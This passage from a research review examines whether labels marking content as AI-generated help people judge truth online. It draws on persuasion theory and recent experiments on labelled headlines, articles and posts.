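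The 60% and 20% in the example are illustrative. The real figures must differ between platforms and topics, and they are hard to measure. Höltervennhoff and colleagues could not find enough real posts that combined an AI image with a true claim, so they rewrote the captions of false posts to make them true. This shortage is poor evidence that AI images mostly accompany falsehoods, because the researchers drew their posts from fact-checking sites, which collect suspicious material. They also expect accurate posts with AI images to become more common, and mention a German tabloid where an "AI journalist" writes 11% of the articles. As ordinary publishers use AI for accurate stories, the same label becomes weaker evidence of falsehood.

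For images and video, origin matters in a second way, regardless of the statistics. A genuine video of a dam bursting is strong evidence that a dam burst, because a camera had to be there, while an AI-made video is hardly evidence at all. A viewer who learns that the clip is AI-made should therefore believe roughly what they would have believed from the caption and the account alone. They may still reasonably believe that the dam burst if the local water authority posted the clip, but they may have little reason to if an unknown account did. This doesn't apply to text, because a written report isn't a recording, whether a person or a machine wrote it.

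How far to rely on the label also depends on what else a viewer can find out. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish between errors that follow a recognisable pattern and errors that look random. If people can tell an adviser's good advice from its bad advice, they should decide case by case whether to follow it. Otherwise, the best they can do is follow whichever is right more often on average, the adviser or themselves. By the same reasoning, a viewer scrolling past a clip they cannot check can reasonably let the label decide, but that would be a poor way to treat a flood warning that a quick search could confirm.

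### The case for labels in five premises

To conclude that AI labels help people calibrate their trust, one needs five premises:

1. People cannot reliably recognise AI content without help.
2. Labels reach AI content, and people notice them.
3. Whether AI made an item bears on whether its claim is true.
4. People who notice a label adjust their trust by the right amount.
5. The change in judgement changes how much the content influences people and what they do.

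Someone who finds AI clips annoying and just wants to skip them needs only the first two. The other three matter because governments and platforms hope to reduce deception.

If people could already spot AI content, a label would add nothing. Höltervennhoff and colleagues held focus groups with 18 people in the EU and the US between December 2024 and February 2025. Participants said they recognised AI images by mistakes such as missing body parts, by a soft or glossy look, or by scenes too absurd to be real. A few found this easy and a few found it hard, but most said it depended on the image. Many of the clues they named are flaws that better generators remove. The participants were also fairly tech-minded, and the study did not test whether they could recognise AI images as they said. Even if a label is redundant on an obvious cartoon, it may tell viewers of a realistic flood clip something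 they could not have seen for themselves.

Labels often fail to reach people. In the September 2026 upload test, platforms labelled only 61% of the AI-made posts. If half of viewers noticed those labels (a made-up figure), people would get the information only about 30% of the times they saw such a post. Most focus group participants said that AI labels had not played a significant role in their time online, and some had never heard of them. Platforms have expanded labelling since then, so more people have probably seen a label by now, but they may still miss one on a particular clip.

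Incomplete labelling also makes a missing label weaker evidence. The 20% in the example is correct only if every unlabelled post is human-made. If some are AI-generated, the correct figure is higher, and viewers cannot tell by how much.

Whether the origin of content is evidence about its truth depends on the environment, not on people, so a better label design cannot change it. Many users seem to assume that origin is evidence about truth. One focus-group participant liked labels because "you don't have to question yourself whether something is real or not". This is reasonable if "real" means that a camera recorded the scene, but not if it means that the story is true. A platform could make its label more informative about truth by putting it only on realistic content that could mislead. This would leave out the illustrations and infographics that carry labels today, but someone would have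 to decide what could mislead, which is slower than reading a file's metadata. It would also go against what most of the focus-group participants wanted, a label on every AI image.

Adjusting trust by the right amount is hard. In the feed of 1,000 posts, viewers should become much more doubtful about labelled posts and slightly less doubtful about unlabelled ones. Trusting unlabelled posts more once labels appear is therefore an error only if viewers go too far or the labelling is too patchy to justify it. Viewers can also doubt labelled posts too much, by treating a 60% chance of falsehood as certainty.

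People can use information about reliability when they get it. Lee and See describe a task in which the brightness of a display showed how reliable each source was, and participants gave more weight to the reliable ones. In another study, pilots used a tool that predicted the paths of aircraft, and knowing that it was not completely reliable helped them divide their attention between the tool and the raw data. Both groups received information about reliability itself, but an AI label gives only the origin of a post, so viewers have to guess how often such posts are false. Their guesses may be poor, because people seldom find out whether a post they scrolled past was true. They may also give too much weight to vivid failures. Lee and See report that people's trust in a machine tends to reflect its worst behaviour, so one notorious deepfake could lower trust in thousands of harmless AI clips.

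The adjustment may also depend on what people want to believe. *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem* (Gawronski, Ng and colleagues, 2026) separates discernment and the overall threshold from "myside bias", the tendency to accept claims that fit one's own views more readily than claims that don't. A viewer could use an AI label as a reason to dismiss a clip that embarrasses their own party and overlook the same label on a clip that embarrasses the other side. That viewer's average trust across both kinds of clip might fall by the right amount, so an experiment would have to measure trust in each kind separately to detect the problem.

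The experiments on text, images and video mostly test this fourth premise, and nearly all of them measure what people say they believe. The fifth premise links belief to influence and conduct. In the framework that Lee and See use, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour only if circumstances allow. A pilot may trust the autopilot but have no time to switch it on. Similarly, someone may doubt the dam clip and still share it because it is exciting or because friends would want to know. Batailler and colleagues cite research by Effron and Raj (2020) suggesting that people are willing to share stories they have seen repeatedly, even when they know the stories are false.

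People can also have good reason to act on a claim they doubt. A viewer who thinks an AI-labelled flood warning is only 40% likely to be true should still leave the house, because staying could be fatal and leaving would only take up an evening. If a label lowered belief in such warnings but people evacuated anyway, a researcher who counted only evacuations would conclude that the label had no effect. Testing the fifth premise therefore requires measuring both what people believe and what they do, and knowing what they stand to lose if they are wrong.

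## How people judge credibility from surface cues

Someone scrolling past the clip of the burst dam doesn't know how often AI clips are false and is unlikely to work it out, so they will probably use a rule of thumb, such as "AI means fake" or "this account is usually right". Psychologists have studied such rules for more than forty years, mostly with written messages about university policies and household products. Their theories narrow the possible effects of an AI label to a few that researchers can tell apart by experiment.

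### Two ways of judging a message

The psychologist Shelly Chaiken proposed the heuristic-systematic model in 1980. *A Theory of Heuristic and Systematic Information Processing* (Chaiken and Ledgerwood, 2015) describes its two modes of thinking. In systematic processing, people try to understand and weigh all the information they have. In heuristic processing, they notice a simple cue and apply a learned rule, such as "experts know best" or "consensus implies correctness". Someone watching a video of a flooded town processes it systematically if they check whether there is a dam upstream, and heuristically if they believe it because thousands of people liked it.

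A cue affects a viewer's judgment only if the viewer knows a rule for interpreting it, the rule comes to mind, and the viewer thinks the rule is reliable in that situation. Two people can therefore notice the same "AI" label and draw opposite conclusions, or none.

Chaiken assumed that people prefer to make as little effort as possible but also want a certain level of confidence in their judgement. According to her sufficiency principle, they keep thinking until they feel confident enough. They try heuristics first, and examine the content only if they are still less confident than they want to be. Even then, they need the time and knowledge to do it. Someone who lives below the dam wants much more confidence than someone on another continent, and so has more reason to examine the content.

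An AI label could narrow or widen this gap. It could make viewers less sure that the clip shows a real event, which would give them a reason to check. Or viewers could treat the label as the answer ("it's AI, so it's fake") and stop thinking about it.

Chaiken and her colleagues later added two motives besides accuracy, which are the wish to defend one's existing views and to make a good impression. Someone defending their views may trust an expert who agrees with them and dismiss one who doesn't on the grounds that outsiders can't be trusted, usually without noticing the inconsistency. This is one way the myside bias described earlier could affect how people use AI labels.

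### How cues and content combine

The two modes can operate at the same time, and Chaiken and her colleagues proposed three ways in which they might combine:

- Attenuation: if the content contradicts the cue, examining the content weakens or cancels the cue's effect.
- Additivity: if the content and the cue agree, each adds to the effect of the other.
- Bias: the cue changes what people expect of the content, and therefore how they read it.

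The original experiments mainly tested when people rely on cues at all. In the first experiment in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing and the Use of Source Versus Message* (Chaiken, 1980), 183 students read an interview with a university administrator. He either praised undergraduates or called them irresponsible, then gave either two or six arguments for an unpopular view, such as that people should sleep much less than eight hours. Some students expected to discuss the same topic at a later session, and others expected a different topic. The table shows how far their opinions moved towards his on a 15-point scale. The figures for the number of arguments are approximate because they are simple averages of the group results.

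| | Expected to discuss this topic | Expected to discuss another topic |
|---|---|---|
| Likable administrator | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| Unlikable administrator | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Six arguments | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Two arguments | 1.3 | 1.5 |

The number of arguments significantly affected only students who expected to discuss the topic, and the administrator's likability significantly affected only those who did not. However, neither effect differed significantly between the two groups (p = 0.24 for arguments and 0.25 for likability). The number of arguments is also an imperfect test of careful reading, because students could have followed the rule of thumb that more arguments make a stronger case.

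Chaiken's second experiment, with 80 students in Toronto, gave clearer support. Either a likable speaker offered one argument for changing the university's terms, or an unlikable speaker offered five. When the change was years away, the likable speaker moved opinions by 4.7 points and the unlikable one by 2.2. When it was coming soon, the figures were 2.8 and 3.7, a difference that could be due to chance. This time the test of whether timing mattered was significant. The results suggest that people rely less on a cue when the issue affects them, but they don't show that people ignore it.

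The first experiment also suggests that judgements based on cues fade. About ten days later, an interviewer phoned the students for what seemed to be an unrelated campus survey. Students who had read the likable administrator's message expecting to discuss a different topic had lost over a third of their opinion change, while those who had expected to discuss his topic had kept most of theirs.

### When a source colours the content

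The bias hypothesis matters most for labels because it implies that a cue can mislead even careful readers. Chaiken and Durairaj Maheswaran tested it in *Heuristic processing can bias systematic processing* (1994). As Chaiken and Ledgerwood describe the experiment, participants read about an invented telephone answering machine, the XT-100. The description supposedly came from either Consumer Reports, a respected product-testing magazine, or a leaflet by the discount chain Kmart. Its arguments were strong, weak or an ambiguous mixture.

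The researchers also varied how much the task mattered. They told some participants that only a small number of people were taking part, that their opinions would count heavily and that shops in their area would stock the product. They told others that they were part of a large group, that individual opinions were unimportant and that the product would be sold elsewhere.

| Did the task matter? | Arguments | What shaped attitudes to the XT-100 |
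|---|---|---|
| No | Any | The source alone |
| Yes | Clear, and at odds with the source's reputation | The arguments alone |
| Yes | Clear, and in line with the source's reputation | The source and the arguments, separately |
| Yes | Ambiguous | Both, and the source also changed how people read the arguments |

The second and third rows support attenuation and additivity. In the last row, participants who had good reason to think carefully did so, but the cue still affected what they thought. They had more favourable thoughts about the same mixed description when they believed it came from Consumer Reports.

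A blurry flood video is ambiguous in a similar way. A viewer may take a strange ripple in the water for a generator's mistake if the video has an AI label, or for poor phone footage if it has the water authority's name. Looking closely could therefore make two viewers more confident in opposite conclusions.

Letting the source influence how one reads a message can be reasonable. Consumer Reports has no stake in selling the product, so it makes sense to read its mixed review more generously. But people risk counting the source twice. In the ambiguous condition, the source influenced what participants thought of the arguments and also affected their attitudes directly. Someone who distrusts a clip because it is AI-made, and then distrusts it more because the label made its details look wrong, may be making this mistake.

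Another experiment is more encouraging about motivated readers. Darke and colleagues (1998), whose work Chaiken and Ledgerwood summarise, told students that 80% of their peers supported or opposed a new exam, according to a poll of either ten students or 1,000. Students whom the exam would not affect gave both polls the same weight, but those who might have to take it gave more weight to the larger one. So when people care about an issue, they may also consider how reliable a cue is, which calibration requires. However, these students knew the size of the poll, and AI labels don't include a comparable figure.

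In a 1991 experiment, Maheswaran and Chaiken found that participants with little at stake examined the content only when it clashed with what a surface cue had led them to expect. An AI label may therefore prompt more thought on a respected newspaper's report than on an anonymous account, because readers expect more from the newspaper.

### The elaboration likelihood model

Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed the other leading theory, the elaboration likelihood model, at about the same time. In their model, people can be persuaded by thinking carefully about arguments, which is the central route, or by relying on simple cues, which is the peripheral route. Chaiken and Ledgerwood say these routes exclude each other, whereas heuristic and systematic processing can occur together and interact.

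This overstates the difference, at least for later versions of Petty and Cacioppo's model. Petty and Briñol (2008), in *Psychological Processes Underlying Persuasion*, accept that a source can bias careful thinking and cite the answering-machine experiment as evidence. They put more emphasis on how a cue's role changes with how much people are thinking. It affects attitudes directly when people are hardly thinking, but can affect how much more they think when they are already thinking a moderate amount. Priester and Petty (1995) found that people examined a message more carefully when they doubted its source's trustworthiness than when they clearly trusted it. If AI labels raise similar doubts, they could work as intended by making people examine the content more carefully.

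When people think hard about a message, its source can serve as an argument, bias their thoughts or change how confident they are in those thoughts. Tormala, Briñol and Petty (2006) tested the effect on confidence by having people read strong or weak arguments for a new painkiller before revealing the source, either a federal research agency or a 14-year-old's class report. Learning that the source was the agency made people like the painkiller more if the arguments were strong, but less if they were weak, because they felt surer of their criticisms. In a 2007 study, the same researchers found this effect on confidence only when people learned the source after reading the message.

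A label in a video's description, which people may open only after watching, could therefore work differently from one on the video itself. If viewers regard AI as an unreliable source, a late label could make them less sure of their first reaction. Someone who had found the dam clip convincing would doubt it more, but someone who had spotted a real inconsistency might doubt their own objection. The EU requires disclosure no later than first exposure, which avoids this problem, although an early label is more likely to bias how people see the clip.

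Classic experiments in this field were small, and at least one well-known result looks much weaker in larger samples. Cacioppo, Petty and Morris (1983) found that argument quality matters more to people who enjoy thinking, a trait called need for cognition. According to FORRT's *Effects of need for cognition on message evaluation, recall, and persuasion*, a replication with 2,365 participants found that strong arguments persuaded people more than weak ones, but not reliably more so among those who enjoy thinking. Ebersole, Alaei and colleagues (2017), in *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat*, used an improved procedure with 1,219 people in nine locations and did find the pattern, but it was much smaller than in the study whose procedure they had copied. So it seems reasonable to use these theories to predict the direction of an effect, but not its size.

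Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) question whether there are two routes. They propose a single route in which people draw conclusions from both cues and arguments, using whichever evidence they can handle and think relevant. In this view, a cue such as "an expert said it" is a short argument. This fits the earlier point that relying on a label can be sensible if the label is informative. It also suggests that careful readers may still use an AI label because they think it relevant.

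### The cues people use online

Online, people have many cues to choose from. Metzger, Flanagin and Medders (2010), in *Social and Heuristic Approaches to Credibility Evaluation Online*, held focus groups with 109 people to find out how they decide what to believe. Metzger and Flanagin (2015), in *Psychological Approaches to Credibility Assessment Online*, list the six heuristics that emerged:

- Reputation: trust a source whose name you recognise over one you don't.
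- Endorsement: trust what other people trust, whether they are friends or thousands of strangers leaving ratings.
- Consistency: believe a claim once an independent source agrees.
- Self-confirmation: believe what fits your existing opinions.
- Expectancy violation: distrust a site that breaks your expectations, for example through typos or requests for unnecessary personal data.
- Persuasive intent: distrust information that seems designed to sell you something.

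An AI label competes with all of these. A familiar account and many likes could outweigh it, and a viewer who wants the clip to be true already has a reason to ignore it. The consistency heuristic is probably the most useful for the dam clip because it leads viewers to check another source, but accounts that reposted the same fake are not independent sources.

A label is perhaps most likely to trigger the expectancy violation heuristic, because people who see what looks like news footage expect that a camera recorded it. Metzger and Flanagin say that people whose expectations are violated reject the site at once, without inspecting its content further, but in Maheswaran and Chaiken's experiment, violated expectations led people to inspect the message more. The experiment is better evidence of what people do, since people in focus groups only describe their own behavior. But its participants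 were given a message to evaluate, whereas someone scrolling a feed can move on.

Metzger and Flanagin also report a survey of 3,991 American adults, who said they used both quick strategies and careful ones, often double-checking facts and looking at other websites. Other studies they cite found that people verify information only "rarely" to "occasionally", and mostly in ways that take little effort. Self-reports may also miss many heuristics, because people can use one without being aware of it.

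People seem to give more weight to cues that are hard to fake. In one study that Metzger and Flanagin describe, customer reviews predicted trust in an online shop better than its reputation or assurance seals, which the shop can control more easily. If so, viewers would take a platform's label more seriously than a creator's own declaration. But on X and YouTube, the wording of the main label doesn't show who applied it.

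### Trusting machines more, or less

Metzger and Flanagin's heuristics mostly concern people and organisations. *The MAIN Model* (Sundar, 2008) added cues that come from technology itself. The name stands for four features of digital media: modality (such as text or video), agency (who or what appears to be the source), interactivity and navigability. Each feature can provide cues, which can trigger heuristics that affect how good and credible the content seems.

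Several of Sundar's heuristics concern agency. For example, the authority heuristic leads people to believe content from an expert or official body, and the machine heuristic leads them to assume that a machine is objective and free of ideological bias. Sundar's main evidence for the machine heuristic is an experiment with Clifford Nass in which everyone read the same online news stories. Participants rated the stories higher in quality when they thought a computer had selected them than when they thought news editors had. On this view, an AI label could make content seem more credible.

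Research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to trust algorithms less than people, suggests the opposite. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, who popularised the term in 2015, found that people avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if it does better than a human forecaster. If viewers have seen enough bad AI content, an AI label should make them trust a clip less.

People sometimes prefer AI to humans and sometimes avoid it. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis in *Psychological Bulletin*, tried to explain when each happens. According to MIT Sloan, it covered more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants. Coders rated how capable AI seemed at each task and how much the task required personal treatment. People preferred AI when it seemed more capable than humans and the task needed no personal treatment, as with predicting a product's sales. They avoided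 it when it seemed less capable.

Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 effect sizes from 76,142 participants and found a slight average aversion to AI (d = −0.21). They say that consumers' resistance depends strongly on context, is changing fast and is often an artefact of how researchers study it. The average is therefore a poor guide to how people will respond to any particular label in 2026.

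These findings suggest that an AI label might make a table of rainfall figures more credible and a story about how the flood victims feel less credible. But neither theory fits the dam clip very well. In the news experiment, the computer had supposedly chosen the stories, not made them up, and the meta-analyses compare AI with people at performing a task. People may have reason to trust a machine's selection of news because it is objective, but that objectivity gives them no reason to trust a video it generated of an event it never recorded.

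The same person may also hold both favorable and unfavorable views of machines. *Machine heuristic* (2024) presents a seven-item scale that measures how strongly people hold the machine heuristic. People associate machines with words such as "expert", "efficient" and "fair", but also "rigid" and "superfluous". These mixed associations are a problem for the MAIN model, because researchers can make almost any result fit it by choosing the heuristic after they see the result. A better test would measure people's beliefs about machines before showing them a label. If the machine heuristic explains a rise in credibility, the rise should be larger among people who score high on the scale.

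### Naming or rating the publisher

Dias, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Emphasizing publishers does not effectively reduce susceptibility to misinformation on social media*, tested whether seeing a headline's publisher helps people tell true from false. In survey experiments with nearly 7,000 Americans, they varied whether people could see the publisher and sometimes emphasised it with a logo. These changes had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the headlines were or whether they intended to share them.

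The likely reason is that people learned little from the publisher's name that they couldn't guess from the headline, since headlines from distrusted sites often sounded implausible. The name mattered mainly when it conflicted with how plausible the headline sounded, as when a distrusted site published a plausible one. If that headline was true, seeing the name would make people less accurate at judging it.

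A real publisher's name is also an ambiguous cue, since people may trust an outlet for its quality or because it shares their politics. *When do sources persuade?* used an invented news outlet and varied its apparent credibility and political slant independently to separate these two reasons. An AI label could be similarly ambiguous if some people read it as "made by a machine" and others as "made by someone lazy".

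A credibility rating gives people more information than a source's name does. Aslett and colleagues (2022) ran a field test of such ratings in *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality and fail to reduce misperceptions*. They asked a randomly chosen group of Americans to install NewsGuard, a browser extension that rates news sites and shows the ratings beside links in search results and social feeds. The study combined surveys of 3,337 people with browsing data from 968 of them. After three weeks, the researchers could not detect any average change in visits to low-quality sites, and the ratings did not reduce belief in popular false claims about COVID-19 and the Black Lives Matter movement. Most people seldom visit low-quality sites, so they had little room to improve, but there was some evidence that the heaviest consumers of unreliable news moved to better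 sources.

In *Source-credibility information and social norms improve truth discernment and reduce engagement with misinformation online*, Prike, Butler and Ecker (2024) had more success with 415 people on a simulated social network where each account had a credibility badge. The badges raised belief in true claims, lowered belief in false ones and reduced sharing of false posts. But participants had a badge too, and their score changed according to how they engaged with true and false posts, so they may have been more careful partly to protect their own score.

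If reliability ratings barely changed people's beliefs when tested in the field, a label that gives only an item's origin is unlikely to do much better. However, an AI label has one advantage over a publisher's name, because people can often guess that a wild headline comes from a poor source but may not be able to tell that a realistic video is AI-made.

### Four possible effects of an AI label

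These theories suggest four roles for an AI label, and experiments that include both true and false items can help distinguish the roles. The predictions below assume that the label is equally common on true and false items, so it is not evidence of whether an item is true.

| Role of the label | Belief in true items | Belief in false items | Highly involved readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative cue ("AI content is unreliable") | Falls | Falls about as much | Smaller fall, if the content is clear |
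| Positive cue ("machines are objective") | Rises | Rises about as much | Smaller rise, if the content is clear |
| Prompt to examine content | Stays the same or rises | Falls | Little change, because they would examine it anyway |
| Bias on how content is read (if the label seems negative) | Falls if the item is ambiguous | Falls if the item is ambiguous | The effect remains and may be stronger |

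A warning label should clearly improve discernment only if it prompts people to examine the content. If people use the label as a simple cue, it mainly shifts their response bias (their overall tendency to judge items true or false) and leaves d′ (their ability to tell true items from false ones) roughly the same, unless AI-generated items really are false more often, as in the earlier feed of 1,000 posts.

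If a label lowers belief equally for true and false items, it could be acting as a negative cue or biasing how people evaluate the content. Researchers could distinguish the two by comparing clear items with ambiguous ones, or by asking participants to list their thoughts, as Chaiken and Maheswaran did. If the label biases evaluation, people should list more criticisms of the content itself, especially when the content is ambiguous and they care about the topic. If it is only a cue, they should believe the item less without listing more criticisms of it.

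Raw belief ratings can be misleading. If people already think a false story is nonsense, a label can hardly lower their belief in it, but it can still lower their belief in a true one. Discernment would then appear to get worse even though the label made people equally suspicious of both. Experiments with AI labels on text therefore need false stories that people find fairly believable.

The prediction that a label will work by prompting people to look more closely also assumes that examining the content helps. Readers can often check a written claim for contradictions or compare it with what they know. But if the label leads a viewer to go frame by frame through a realistic AI video of a dam bursting, and they find nothing wrong, they may become more convinced that it happened. Looking for a report from the town would be a better check.

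## AI labels on text: do readers separate true from false?

In most experiments on text, AI labels make readers slightly more doubtful of anything labeled, whether it is true or false. If labels prompted closer reading, the effect should show up in these experiments, since written claims are easier to check than realistic video. One recent study instead reports that labels made false posts more believable and true posts less believable.

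### The same doubt for true and false headlines

Early experiments labelled only one kind of text, such as headlines written by people, or did not compare true stories with false ones. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments, with 4,976 people in the US and the UK, that varied both whether a person or an AI wrote the headlines and whether the headlines were true.

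In the first, nearly 2,000 Americans saw 16 headlines in late summer 2023, presented like Facebook posts but without a publisher's name. Eight were for true stories from mainstream news outlets, and eight were for false stories collected from fact-checking sites. Each story had its original headline and one that ChatGPT had written from the full article. Half of the participants rated the headlines' accuracy on a six-point scale, and the other half rated how likely they would be to share them.

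One group saw no labels. Another saw "Generated by Artificial Intelligence" on every AI-written headline, and a third saw it on only half of them. In a fourth group, half of the labels were wrongly placed on headlines written by people. A fifth group saw a "false" label on every false headline, but no AI labels.

Half of the labelled headlines in this study were true, so readers had no reason to consider the AI label when judging accuracy. But they rated AI-written headlines 0.21 points less accurate with the label than without it, and the drop was about as large for true headlines as for false ones. Headlines by human journalists that were wrongly given the label also scored between 0.12 and 0.20 points lower on accuracy and sharing combined, depending on the comparison group, and this drop tended to be larger for true headlines.

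Readers were reacting to the label, not the writing. Without labels, they rated ChatGPT's versions 0.23 points more accurate than the originals, and the label lowered ratings by about the same amount.

Readers who saw no labels could already tell the stories apart fairly well, rating true ones 1.32 points higher than false ones. Labels lowered ratings of both kinds by a similar amount, so they changed response bias without improving discernment.

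The "false" label lowered ratings by 0.56 points and the AI label by 0.17 on the same combined measure, so participants evidently did not read "AI-generated" as "false". The difference in usefulness is larger than the difference in ratings, because the "false" label lowered belief only in false headlines, while much of the AI label's effect was on true ones.

### What readers think "AI-generated" means

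In March 2024, Altay and Gilardi ran a second experiment to find out why the label causes doubt. About 3,000 people in the US and the UK rated ten of the headlines, and some first read one of three definitions of "AI-generated". In the mildest definition, a journalist had written the article and AI had only improved its clarity and style. In the middle one, a journalist had chosen the topic and provided sources, and AI had written a first draft. In the strongest, AI had chosen the topic and written everything.

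The label lowered ratings by 0.10 points when it came with no definition and by 0.08 points with the strongest definition. It had no significant effect with the two milder definitions. Readers who get no explanation therefore seem to assume that no human was involved. When asked directly, participants agreed most strongly that the label means AI wrote the whole article, and they tended to doubt that it means AI chose the topic.

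The milder definitions both reduced AI's role and mentioned a journalist, and readers may have found the journalist reassuring regardless of how much AI did. A definition in which a person checks an article written entirely by AI would help separate the effect of human involvement from the effect of AI's smaller role.

Altay and Gilardi call the assumption that labelled articles are fully automated unrealistic, because large news organisations mostly use AI under supervision. The assumption may become more realistic in the EU, where the labelling duty exempts text under human editorial control. If an outlet labels only what the law requires, its labelled articles will lack that oversight, and readers who assume that nobody checked them will often be right.

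A clearer label would also not make readers better at spotting false stories. If it stopped them from trusting labelled text less, they would presumably regain trust in false headlines as well as true ones.

### A reminder about AI shrank the penalty

Altay and Gilardi recruited people who had signed up for paid online surveys. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) used a better sample of 3,861 British adults, drawn from a panel that recruits households at random from postal addresses. In mid-2024, each of them read an article about universal basic income on a page that looked like BBC News. For half of them, the article ended with an "AI" icon and the sentence "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence".

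The label lowered confidence in the article's accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale, or about 4% of the scale's range. Accuracy ratings fell by the same proportion of the range in Altay and Gilardi's first experiment. The agreement is reassuring, given that one study labelled headlines and the other put its label at the end of a full article.

The label also slightly reduced interest in learning more about basic income, but it had no detectable effect on support for the policy or on general concern about misinformation. Support could change, since a one-sided version of the article raised it by 0.31 points compared with a balanced one.

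Half of the participants first read a short introduction to generative AI, which explained that online news media had started using it. The label lowered perceived accuracy by 0.24 points among people who had not read the introduction and by about 0.08 among those who had. Wang and colleagues had expected the drop to be larger among those who read it.

The researchers suggest that the introduction made AI seem normal, so the label came as less of a shock. That may be part of the explanation, but the penalty is the difference between the scores of the labelled and unlabelled articles, and both scores changed. Among people who had read the introduction, the labelled article scored about 0.11 points higher and the unlabelled one 0.05 points lower. In the analysis without survey weights, the unlabelled article scored 0.12 points lower, which accounted for about half of the reduction in the penalty.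 People who have just learned that news sites use AI may well suspect any article of being AI-written.

The introduction also told people that news media use AI "to help produce" reports, which is close to Altay and Gilardi's milder definitions. Perhaps it worked the same way, by suggesting that humans are still involved. Wang and colleagues did not design the experiment to distinguish these explanations.

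If familiarity weakens the effect, the penalty may be smaller now than in 2024, when just over half of the people asked in this sample had heard little or nothing about generative AI. Altay and Gilardi thought the penalty could grow or shrink, depending on whether people come to associate AI mainly with deception or with ordinary work.

In the British study, labels reduced belief. But everyone read about the same policy and no version of the article was false, so the study couldn't test whether this reduction helps people judge what is true.

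### Doubt about the publisher

Readers can also doubt the publisher instead of the article. In *Or they could just not use it?*, Toff and Simon (2023) showed 1,483 Americans one of three news stories generated by an AI company's system. The stories covered the *Barbie* film, a summit of the BRICS countries (Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa) and the criminal case against Hunter Biden. All three carried the byline of an invented outlet, "Intelligent Press", and some copies had a notice at the top saying the outlet had used AI to generate the article.

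Trust in the outlet fell from 5.9 to 5.5 on a 0-to-10 scale, while ratings of the article's accuracy and fairness hardly changed. This differs from the other two studies, perhaps because participants could express disapproval by rating the outlet lower. The notice described the system as fully autonomous, which Altay and Gilardi's participants had assumed without being told.

Some of the articles also ended with a list of links to the news reports the AI had drawn on. In Toff and Simon's regression table, the label lowered trust in the outlet by 0.60 points without the list and by about 0.29 with it. They conclude that the list largely counteracted the loss of trust, but it only roughly halved the loss, and the difference of 0.31 has a standard error of 0.24, so chance could easily have produced it. The remaining loss is just as uncertain, and could plausibly be anything from nothing to the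 full 0.6 points. Listing sources is a sensible thing for an outlet to do anyway, but this experiment doesn't establish that it repairs trust.

Trust fell mainly among people who already trusted the news and people who did well on a short quiz about journalism, with questions such as what a press release is. The label neither raised nor lowered trust among people in this sample who distrust journalists, although Toff and Simon had wondered whether such people might welcome news produced by AI. These comparisons between groups are imprecise, and only just reached statistical significance in some of the models.

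More than 80% of participants said that outlets should tell readers when they use AI. But an outlet that does so may lose some of their trust, a loss it would avoid by not disclosing its AI use, at least until someone found out.

### A study in which false posts gained credibility

The most recently published experiment, by Lin and Zhang (2026), departs most from this pattern. In *Visible sources and invisible risks*, published in the *Journal of Science Communication*, they asked 433 people in China to rate eight short posts in the style of the social network Weibo. The posts covered food and cancer, washing food, heart health and eye disease. GPT-4 wrote them all from articles on an official Chinese site that debunks scientific rumours. Four posts gave the correct information and four repeated the rumour.

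The survey software randomly assigned each post either a label or no label. The label, in red above the text, read "Attention: The content was detected as being generated by AI". Participants knew that some posts were wrong, and rated each post's credibility on a five-point scale.

Lin and Zhang predicted that labels would lower belief in false posts and raise it in true ones, but they report the opposite. Readers can check this claim against the coefficients from their main regression, which the table below lists with labelled true posts as the zero point.

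| | Without label | With label | Effect of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| True posts | +0.21 | 0 | −0.21 |
| False posts | −0.63 | +0.09 | +0.71 |
| Gap between true and false | 0.84 | −0.09 | −0.92 |

The effects run in the directions Lin and Zhang describe. They cite −0.92 as evidence about false posts, but that figure is the change in the gap between true and false posts. The label's effect on false posts was 0.71 points, still more than three times its effect on true ones. Averaged over all eight posts, labels raised trust by about a quarter of a point.

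Readers found true posts clearly more credible than false ones when the posts had no labels, but could not tell them apart when the posts were labeled. This result is also more drastic than the phrase "crossover effect" suggests.

Lin and Zhang's pretest makes it unlikely that someone accidentally swapped the codes for labelled and unlabelled posts, although correcting such a swap would make the results match their original predictions almost perfectly. In the pretest, 50 people rated draft posts, and the true posts that Lin and Zhang kept scored at least a full point higher than the false ones. That gap is close to the one they later found for unlabelled posts and very different from the one for labelled posts.

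### How far to trust the crossover

The pretest creates a different problem, because Lin and Zhang kept only false posts that scored between 1.5 and 2.5 out of 5 and true posts that scored above 3.5. The false posts' scores had little room to fall and plenty of room to rise, so the experiment could hardly have detected a strong negative effect on them. This can't explain the rise by itself, because unlabelled false posts had just as much room. But with posts chosen this way, anything that made ratings depend less on content would have raised the false posts' scores and lowered the true posts' scores. A large red notice might do this by drawing attention away from the text.

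The study also used only two false posts per topic, and the label's effect differed greatly between topics. For the false food posts, the label raised credibility by about 1.05 points among people with average attitudes to AI. If both topics count equally, the overall figure of 0.71 implies a rise of only about 0.4 for the false posts on heart and eye health. So one or two false food posts may account for much of the result. Lin and Zhang found no significant variation in credibility between posts in general, but they acknowledge that this check had little power with so few posts.

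The label's wording may also matter. A red "Attention" should make people more wary, which makes the rise harder to explain, but "was detected" could reassure readers, who might infer that the platform examined the post and found nothing wrong apart from AI authorship. The experiment ran from March to May 2024, before China's current rules, which would call for the more tentative "suspected".

The best reason for doubt is that a very similar experiment found no such effect. Li and Yang (2024), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content Labels On Perceived Accuracy*, recruited 800 people through the same Chinese survey platform in April 2024 and also used texts about health and food. Each participant read two accurate and two inaccurate texts, and either all four had a label or none did. The label had a yellow warning sign and the words "Content generated by AI".

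On a seven-point scale, labels lowered the perceived accuracy of accurate texts by 0.02 points and raised that of inaccurate ones by 0.01. People rated accurate texts 1.16 points higher than inaccurate ones without labels and 1.13 points higher with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Li and Yang did find that labels made people slightly less willing to share accurate texts and slightly more willing to share inaccurate ones, an effect in the same direction as Lin and Zhang's.

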